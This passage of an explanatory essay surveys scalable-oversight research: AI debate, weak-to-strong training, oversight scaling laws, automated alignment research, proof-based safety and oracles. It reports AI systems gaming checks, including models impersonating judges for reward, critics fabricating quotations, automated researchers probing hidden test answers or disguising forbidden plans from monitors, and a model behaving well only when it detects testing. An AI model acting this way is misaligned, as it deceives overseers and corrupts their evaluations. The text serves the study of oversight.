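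The average change was small because two large changes nearly cancelled out. The judges' accuracy rose from 62 to 84 percent in the 218 sessions where the adviser argued for the right answer, and fell from 61 to 37 percent in the 230 where it argued for the wrong one. The adviser was GPT-4o, which is far from the strongest model today, but it could still talk many people out of a correct answer.

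Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technical developments. In the main one, each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after the debate, while a single adviser did not improve it. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so more than half of the gain from debate only brought accuracy up to chance. Combining the votes of several judges, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent, but letting judges discuss the debate did not improve it.

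### Debate before AI judges

If AI systems produced millions of answers, people could not read every debate about them, so developers would like to use weaker AI models as judges. The evidence that this works is mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, which could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72 to 48 percent. Rahman and colleagues got a better result by giving AI judges human-like backgrounds and beliefs. After debate, these judges were 78.5 percent accurate, more than the human judges were on the same kind of claim.

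Training is a harsher test, because a model that earns a reward whenever the judge approves will learn whatever wins approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had no answer key. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned to insert comments that posed as the judge or a critic, and it did this about 90 percent of the time by 30 percent of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

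Adding a critic that earned a reward when the judge rejected a solution prevented most of this. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6 percent without the critic to 74.7 percent with it, which closed about 45 percent of the remaining gap to a model trained on the answer key (77.3 percent). More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. Developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training, so they need a method that does not lose accuracy if they train too long.

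The critic also learned tricks. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, until the researchers limited their length. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution it was attacking. Letting the solver reply helped with the weaker judge, but had made no difference with the stronger one. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce players that fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

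### Strong students and weak teachers

A different approach accepts that the judge will make mistakes and hopes that the stronger model won't copy them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models on answers from weak ones and measured

share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap. This can work because a strong model may already know how to do the task, so the teacher's answers only have to indicate which task people want.

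Results varied by task. On standard language tests with the largest gap, plain training recovered about 25 percent. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher, raised this to nearly 80 percent. On chess puzzles, the weakest teachers produced almost no gain. When the task was to predict which chatbot responses people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 percent. This is discouraging because developers use such predictions to train AI systems.

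Later results have been both worse and better. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that when the student's training material differed from the teacher's, the student did worse than its teacher for 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Two human researchers had spent a week adjusting known methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap between two small models. The Claude copies recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

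Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. But when the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, it gave no measurable improvement. Some of the Claude copies also gamed the test. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the teacher. Because the researchers still understood the methods, they were able to disqualify these entries. Anthropic warns that later systems might produce an "alien science" that would be much harder for people to check.

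### How success falls as the gap grows

Most experiments compare a few pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how an overseer's success depends on the size of the gap. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is O and its opponent's is S, then

overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

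An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50 percent of games, and one rated 400 points lower wins about one in eleven. Each model also had a general rating, based on how often people preferred its responses to those of other chatbots.

The models played four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them. In Debate, the overseer is the judge. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malfunction in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, one model role-plays an AI system trying to escape from a company, while another plays its monitor.

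The overseer's chance of success generally fell as the gap in general ability grew. At a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates were 51.7 percent for Debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames. Debate's much higher rate is close to the 50 percent a judge would get by guessing. The models' general ratings ranged only from 1,103 to 1,377, so these estimates extend the fitted lines beyond the data.

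The outcome of each game depended on which side gained more from general ability. More capable models were better at judging debates but hardly better at winning them. In Backdoor Code the attackers gained more, because more capable attackers produced working malfunctions more often. They were no better at hiding the ones that worked.

### A chain of judges

If the problem is a large gap in capability between overseer and system, people might use a model they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that one to oversee the next. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues calculate the overall chance of success by multiplying the chances for each step.

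Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the model people trust at the start, and that general ability helps both sides equally. Suppose also that the game favors the overseer, who has a 400-point advantage against an equally capable opponent. With n equal steps, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

[1 ÷ (1 + 10^((800/n − 400)/400))]ⁿ

| Steps | Gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
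|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 points | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 points | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 points | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 points | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are much better than one, but eight are worse than four, because each extra step is another chance to fail. Even the best chain fails two times in three. If the overseer starts with no advantage, adding steps lowers the success rate, from 1 percent with one step to 0.3 percent with four. So a chain helps only in games where catching a fault is easier than hiding one from an equally capable opponent.

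The multiplication also treats the steps as independent. In practice, a dishonest model that got through the second step would become the overseer in the third, and could approve its successor without checking it.

Chains have worked better in training, where a student can correct its teacher's honest mistakes. Burns and colleagues got better results on chess puzzles by training models of intermediate size in turn than by having the weakest model teach the strongest directly, though this helped little on language tests and not at all on predicting preferences. *Trust Functions* (2026) first discards the teacher's less trustworthy answers, and reports gains that accumulate as each student teaches the next. But Leike pointed out that people soon reach a level where the assistant does tasks they can't check directly. A system might recognize such tasks and behave well only on those that people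 can check.

### Why judges go wrong

Judges can find a wrong answer convincing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, and so became less accurate. Judges can still be misled when an opponent objects. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device: padding, jargon, faulty logic, or repeated emphasis on an early claim. The devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric. It better indicates how far a maker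 could sway judges by testing its arguments in advance.

Long arguments also cause trouble, because a judge who can't follow one may rely on its tone or length instead. Word limits stopped the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment from winning this way, but they also prevent an honest critic from fully explaining a subtle error. In the obfuscated arguments Barnes described, even an honest expert cannot say which step is wrong.

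Critics add less protection if they make the same mistakes as the maker, just as proof checkers do if they share code. If a maker gets 10 percent of its answers wrong, and half of these errors come from a false belief that all the critics share, at least 5 percent of the answers will contain an error that nobody catches, however many critics people add. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines what happens when two models know different things. This difference in knowledge could explain how a student with 60 percent accuracy can reach 75 percent by learning from a teacher with 70 percent.

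Carro and colleagues saw something similar in panels of seven AI judges. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels that mixed models, the rates were 11.1 and 27.8 percent, so discussion moved the minority towards the truth.

### Small gaps, known answers and short deceptions

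The gaps between judge and system in these experiments are small compared with the one that worries people. The judge in the mathematics experiment could solve 67 percent of the problems, and the best model it might have trained solved 77 percent. Burns and colleagues used much larger differences in computing power, but their strong models had learned from text by people who could already do the tasks. A system could not have learned superhuman abilities from such text, so a weak teacher might find those abilities harder to elicit.

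Because these experiments need known answers, researchers also tend to use mathematics, code and settled facts. Kenton and colleagues think the most important open question is whether debate also helps on tasks without an answer key, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

Finally, the stronger system seldom has a plan of its own. Researchers usually assign it the wrong side of a question or tell it to cheat, and it has one short exchange to do it in. When Kenton and colleagues told their model to give wrong answers, it sometimes revealed this to the judge, and it soon learned in training to ignore the instruction because correct answers earned more reward. A system with a lasting reason to deceive could give honest answers for months, learn what its judges check, and then lie once about something important.

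## Plans that depend on trustworthy outputs

Several plans for handling very capable AI systems would have those systems do part of the safety work. These plans can succeed only if people can tell good work from bad, and AI safety researchers have disagreed for years about how hard that would be.

### The dispute about checking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the most pessimistic view in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thinks somebody will have to carry out a "pivotal act", a large action that stops everyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world. If people can't already perform such an act, an AI system's plan for one must use facts they don't know, so they can't work out everything the plan would do. If they could, the system would be weaker than they are in that field. Yudkowsky concludes that if an output is powerful enough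 to save the world, people can't check it first and then use it safely. He adds that a system that understands its situation can choose outputs that deceive whoever inspects them.

Yudkowsky gives the example of showing people in the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. They wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they don't know. If somebody built it for them, they could feel the cold air, but they would have much more trouble foreseeing its side effects. Even the chemists who introduced a common family of refrigerants around 1930 didn't foresee the damage to the ozone layer, which nobody worked out until the 1970s. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest when people have to foresee every consequence before the first use, and weaker when they can try something on a small scale. The certification of the Riemann proof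 doesn't refute him, because people were checking a theorem, not the effects of an action.

In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. But he dislikes the idea of a pivotal act, and he thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about checking. In his experience, checking work is much easier than producing it in nearly every field of research. When a commenter asked for examples, he said that people can recognize a good computer science paper they couldn't have written, measure how well a graphics chip works without being able to design one, and confirm that quantum mechanics explains what physicists observe far more easily than they could have invented it. He thinks the same holds in philosophy and alignment research, but grants that the evidence there is less objective.

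Other commenters offered counterexamples, including Alfred Kempe's proof that four colors are enough to color any map, which mathematicians generally accepted for eleven years before finding the flaw. This counts against checking by reading more than against checking in general, since anyone who tried to write Kempe's proof in a proof assistant today would get stuck at the false step. Commenters also mentioned fraud and espionage, where somebody is trying to deceive the checker. Christiano answered that making hardware that only looks useful is harder than making useful hardware, and that recognizing a good argument that the hardware is useless is easier than making the deceptive hardware. This is plausible for a chip, because people can run it on their own problems, but less convincing for a prediction about how a future AI system will behave, because they can't test the prediction that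 way.

Another commenter pointed out that if plans keep getting more complex, people will eventually be unable to check them, so a lot depends on how much time weaker AI systems have to help before then. This worry has support from the oversight experiments in which success fell as the capability gap grew.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth thinks his expectations about AI differ from Christiano's mostly because they disagree about how easy outputs are to check. He expects that careful research into almost any object in his house, such as the keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, would reveal faults that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so companies have little reason to fix such faults. One example is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which he and Christiano once debated. It blows air from the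 room out through the hose, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. The owner feels the cold stream and may never notice the leak. Wentworth expects similar faults in alignment work that people delegate to AI systems, because people don't know exactly what they want or what to pay attention to.

One commenter replies that buyers have limited effort to spend on a choice, and that a product can be well worth having even if months of research would reveal possible improvements. The commenter also finds that research into popular products mostly turns up clever features. Household goods are therefore good evidence that people will miss faults in delegated work, but not that the faults will be disastrous, since a refrigerator with badly designed shelves still keeps food cold.

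In another, more worrying example from Wentworth, a company has 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product. The company can't test the whole product before launch, and a mistake in any part ruins it. If each worker succeeds 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the product works only 37 percent of the time. After a failure, finding out whose part was wrong may take a large project.

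Christiano's best examples are artifacts that people can try out and improve, while Yudkowsky is concerned with an action that nobody can undo. Both could be right about their own cases. A commenter on Wentworth's post concludes that people who distrust an AI system should give it tasks whose results are particularly easy to verify. Such tasks may not be enough to make later, more capable systems safe.

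### Having AI systems do alignment research

Leike thinks AI systems can do much of the work. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that an automated alignment researcher as capable as a human is in sight, and that if people could work out how to align a superintelligent system, so could this researcher. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) develops this plan. He uses Leike's term "minimum viable product" for an AI system that does every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Such a system need not be superintelligent, so people would have to check work only slightly beyond their own.

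The artifacts these plans depend on are research results, such as a training method, a test for deception or a well-supported case that the next model is safe to use. Carlsmith separates these by how people would check them. Some aim to improve a number that people can measure, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, which people can check with further experiments or formal methods and have a good record of judging. Conceptual research includes identifying dangers that nobody has yet observed and combining many kinds of evidence into a judgment about safety. People can check it only by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophers and futurists have worked this way for a long time and still disagree widely.

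Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental work. He would then use it to find better ways to check conceptual work, for instance by running many experiments on methods such as debate. He also suggests studying how an AI system behaves on tasks that people can check, to learn how far to trust it on tasks they can't. A system secretly pursuing its own goals could interfere with both kinds of evidence, so he treats detecting such systems as especially important.

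The plan's weakest check is the final judgment about safety. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this judgment could be catastrophically wrong even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice, and reviewers may be bad at spotting mistakes that no human researcher would make.

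Even correct papers can mislead people who combine them badly. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goals. Ten studies test for signs of this and find none. A safe model would pass every study, and a dangerous one would pass each study half the time. If the studies are independent, a dangerous model would pass all ten only once in 1,024 times, so the chance that this model is dangerous falls to about 0.1 percent. But suppose all ten studies rely on the same assumption about how models work. If the assumption has a 10 percent chance of being false, and any model would pass all ten studies when it is false, the chance that this model is dangerous is about 9 percent. A hundred more studies with the same assumption would hardly reduce it.

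In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues point out that here people might discover them only after deploying a dangerous model. They suggest having an AI system replace a large body of research with a few new studies that convey most of the same lessons. People could check these studies more carefully and would have fewer hidden connections between results to worry about.

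### How people judged the first results

The first substantial results from 2026 concern problems whose solutions can be scored. When Wen and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude to find ways to train a strong model with a weak teacher, the researchers spent far less time understanding and verifying the solutions than they would have needed to propose them. This supports Christiano's view. But none of the researchers had predicted how Claude would cheat. In one case, it changed the five test answers it was least sure of, one at a time, and resubmitted its work after each change to see whether the score rose. This revealed the correct answers, which the researchers had hidden.

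Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied problems closer to the practical work of alignment. They chose ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and giving in to tricks that elicit harmful answers. For each, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods and trying them on a small model. The researchers measured how much each method closed the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one on each of three to five public tests. They combined these results so that a method scored zero if even one test showed no improvement, and they rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten behaviors, the top-scoring method also improved results on a further test that Claude had never seen.

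Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the behaviors, and Claude's best method beat the best human one each time. But each human idea was tried only once, while Claude's score was the best of roughly 150. Even if all 150 methods had been equally good, some would have scored higher by chance. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result more as a sign that AI systems can supply promising methods for people to refine than as a contest.

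Claude produced 1,601 methods, too many for people to inspect by rerunning them. Before each experiment, Claude had to write a short paper describing the method so it couldn't invent a justification after seeing the result. Other copies of Claude Opus 4.8 checked that the code matched the paper and didn't use forbidden data. A later search of the records found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, Claude resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

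Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the search caught most of the cheating, because the model still tended to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning. That tendency may not last. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The monitors were also the same model as the researchers they were checking, so they may have shared some blind spots. And Claude wasn't trying hard to avoid detection. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that when people deliberately corrupted safety research, auditors had trouble catching it.

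### Accepting only what comes with a proof

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 that people build powerful AI systems only if they can prove that the systems meet human-written requirements. They expected AI systems to find the proofs, which a simple, trusted program would then check. AI systems would also work out what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, because it is much easier to prove things about code. People would receive a program or device with a certificate that it meets the requirements.

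In 2024 David Dalrymple and coauthors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, described a family of such plans as "guaranteed safe AI". Each has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program led by Dalrymple, to develop tools for this approach and try them in fields such as energy. ARIA has since emphasized tools for writing models, specifications and proofs over training its own AI systems.

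AI systems have become very good at finding proofs, so the weakest check is now whether the world model is accurate. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm in the model is at most ε, and that the model's probability for any event differs from the true one by at most δ. Then

true chance of harm ≤ ε + δ

If a proof puts the chance of harm at no more than one in a million, but the model it relies on could be wrong by 1 percent, people can conclude only that the chance of harm is at most about 1 percent. A better proof wouldn't lower that limit, because the model's error has to be estimated by observing the world.

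In August 2003, three high-voltage lines in Ohio failed while carrying less than their rated load, because they touched overgrown trees. The failures helped start a blackout that affected about 50 million people. A controller proven never to overload a line would have met its specification even as these lines failed. People can add trees to the model the proof relies on, but nobody has a complete list of what else that model should include.

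Supporters of these plans can reply that a world model need not be exact. It can cover a wide range of possible conditions, and the system must then be safe in all of them. Engineers similarly design bridges to hold more weight than they expect. But people still have to choose the range, and if it is too wide, no useful system will pass. If an AI system writes the world model, people also have to check that the model doesn't leave out the danger that matters.

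For some questions, people don't know what to put in the specification. Wentworth imagines an AI system giving him a proof that a particular refrigerator is the best one for him, given his long-term values. He couldn't verify it, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly. Proofs are much more useful for narrow requirements, such as that a power station's software never obeys a command without a valid digital signature. Such proofs could make it harder for a hostile AI system to do damage, even if nobody can prove that the AI itself is safe.

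### Limiting a system to answering questions

A more modest plan is to build an oracle, a system that only answers questions. It would have no control over machines, money or other computers, and people would decide what to do with its answers.

How well people could check an answer depends on what they ask. If they ask for the factors of a number or a formal proof of a theorem, the answer itself contains what they need to check it. If they ask which of two economic policies would be better for the country, they may not know even years later whether the answer was right.

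Restricting the form of an oracle's answers removes some dangers, but it doesn't make the answers easier to verify. An oracle that has to choose from a list of 1,000 options conveys at most about 10 bits of information per answer, too little for a hidden program or a persuasive essay. But it could still wrongly answer that a dangerous microbe is safe to release, since a yes or no takes only one bit.

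Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke described a way to remove an oracle's reason to manipulate its readers. Suppose people ask it each week to predict next month's wheat price. In a random 1 percent of weeks, a machine seals the answer so that nobody reads it, and later scores it against the real price. In the other weeks, people read the answer, but the oracle receives no score. It therefore can't raise its score by influencing its readers, and its best strategy is to predict what the price would be if nobody read its answer.

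This approach works only for questions whose answers people will eventually learn without the oracle. It also assumes that the oracle's only goal is a high score on the current question, which people would have to establish in some other way. It doesn't help with designs or plans, because nobody can score a plan for preventing a war, for example, unless somebody carries it out.

The plan is weakest when people decide whether to act on an answer they can't check. An oracle that has been right for a year will earn their trust, and they may start following its advice automatically. If they follow its instructions for a complicated project, its lack of direct control over the world provides little protection. They are in the position Yudkowsky describes, carrying out instructions whose effects they can't foresee.

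### A training method said to make models honest

Suppose an AI system far more capable than people produces a new method for training other models, along with a claim that the resulting models are honest, meaning that they never state what they believe to be false. Chen and colleagues' work on deception is a small, real version of this case. Across several runs, Claude's methods closed an average of 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score on the tests they targeted, compared with an average of 20 percent for proposals from six human researchers.

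To verify the claim, people could start with what they can prove. They could prove that the training program does what its description says and never reads the test questions. They might also prove something about the reward. Suppose the method has a model state the probability p that a claim is true, and gives it a penalty of (1 − p)² if the claim is true and p² if it is false. If the model really believes the probability is q, the penalty it expects is

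q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest when p = q, so honesty is the model's best strategy. A model that believes 70 percent and says so expects a penalty of 0.21, while one that says 90 percent expects 0.25. But this is a theorem about the penalty. It doesn't show that training will produce a model that keeps trying to minimize the penalty in new situations. People also can't calculate the penalty for a claim unless they find out whether it is true. Nobody has a formal definition of what a neural network believes, so they can't yet write "this model is honest" as a statement for a proof assistant to check.

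Chen and colleagues could test much more about the deception method than they could prove. It still helped on a test that Claude hadn't seen, in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and on a model 4.5 times as large. These tests rule out some possible failures, such as the method only teaching a model the answers to particular questions.

However, models can behave well in tests because they recognize that they are being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0 percent on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behavior because it realized when it was being tested.

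Training aimed at a test can also improve the score without improving much else. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that training a model on dilemmas similar to those in one of its tests reduced bad behavior on that test but not in separate audits. Training on documents about the principles behind good behavior, and on stories about AI systems acting admirably, carried over better. In December, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic increasingly needs to look inside its models to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. A method that passes every available test could therefore still fail in a situation unlike any of them.

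People would have to rely on argument for the claim they care about most, that the trained models stay honest when nobody can check their answers. A model might have learned to say what it believes, or it might have learned to say what its graders will accept. If the graders know the right answer to every test question, both kinds of model give the same answers, and more questions of that kind won't distinguish them. Researchers could look for a difference inside the models, or ask experts to grade some answers that the original graders couldn't. Both would provide useful evidence, but people would still have to argue that it applies to questions no expert can answer.

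Someone can understand every step of a training program without knowing what the resulting network has learned. Most of Claude's methods in Chen and colleagues' study were variations on published techniques, and a researcher could follow each step by reading the accompanying paper. But a far more capable system might propose a method based on ideas no researcher knows, and people would then have to understand those ideas before they could predict where the method might fail.

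The method would be fairly easy to reproduce if it came as a program. Each of Claude's methods took about half an hour to train on a single chip, and the researchers published their code. The result may be harder to reproduce. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can adopt different values after identical alignment training, depending on the text they were trained on beforehand. A laboratory that applies the method to its own model should therefore repeat the tests instead of relying on the original results.

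Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score in a simulated audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for plans in which each model helps align the next, but Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, and the audit covered just ten kinds of behavior.

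To deploy the method safely, people could start with a model that answers questions about train times, keep the older model available, and check a random sample of the new model's answers. An occasional lie would do little harm, and they would have a good chance of noticing if lies were common. They would need much stronger evidence that the method works before using it on a model that will judge whether its successor is honest, because people who relied on that model's judgment might have no other way to discover a lie.
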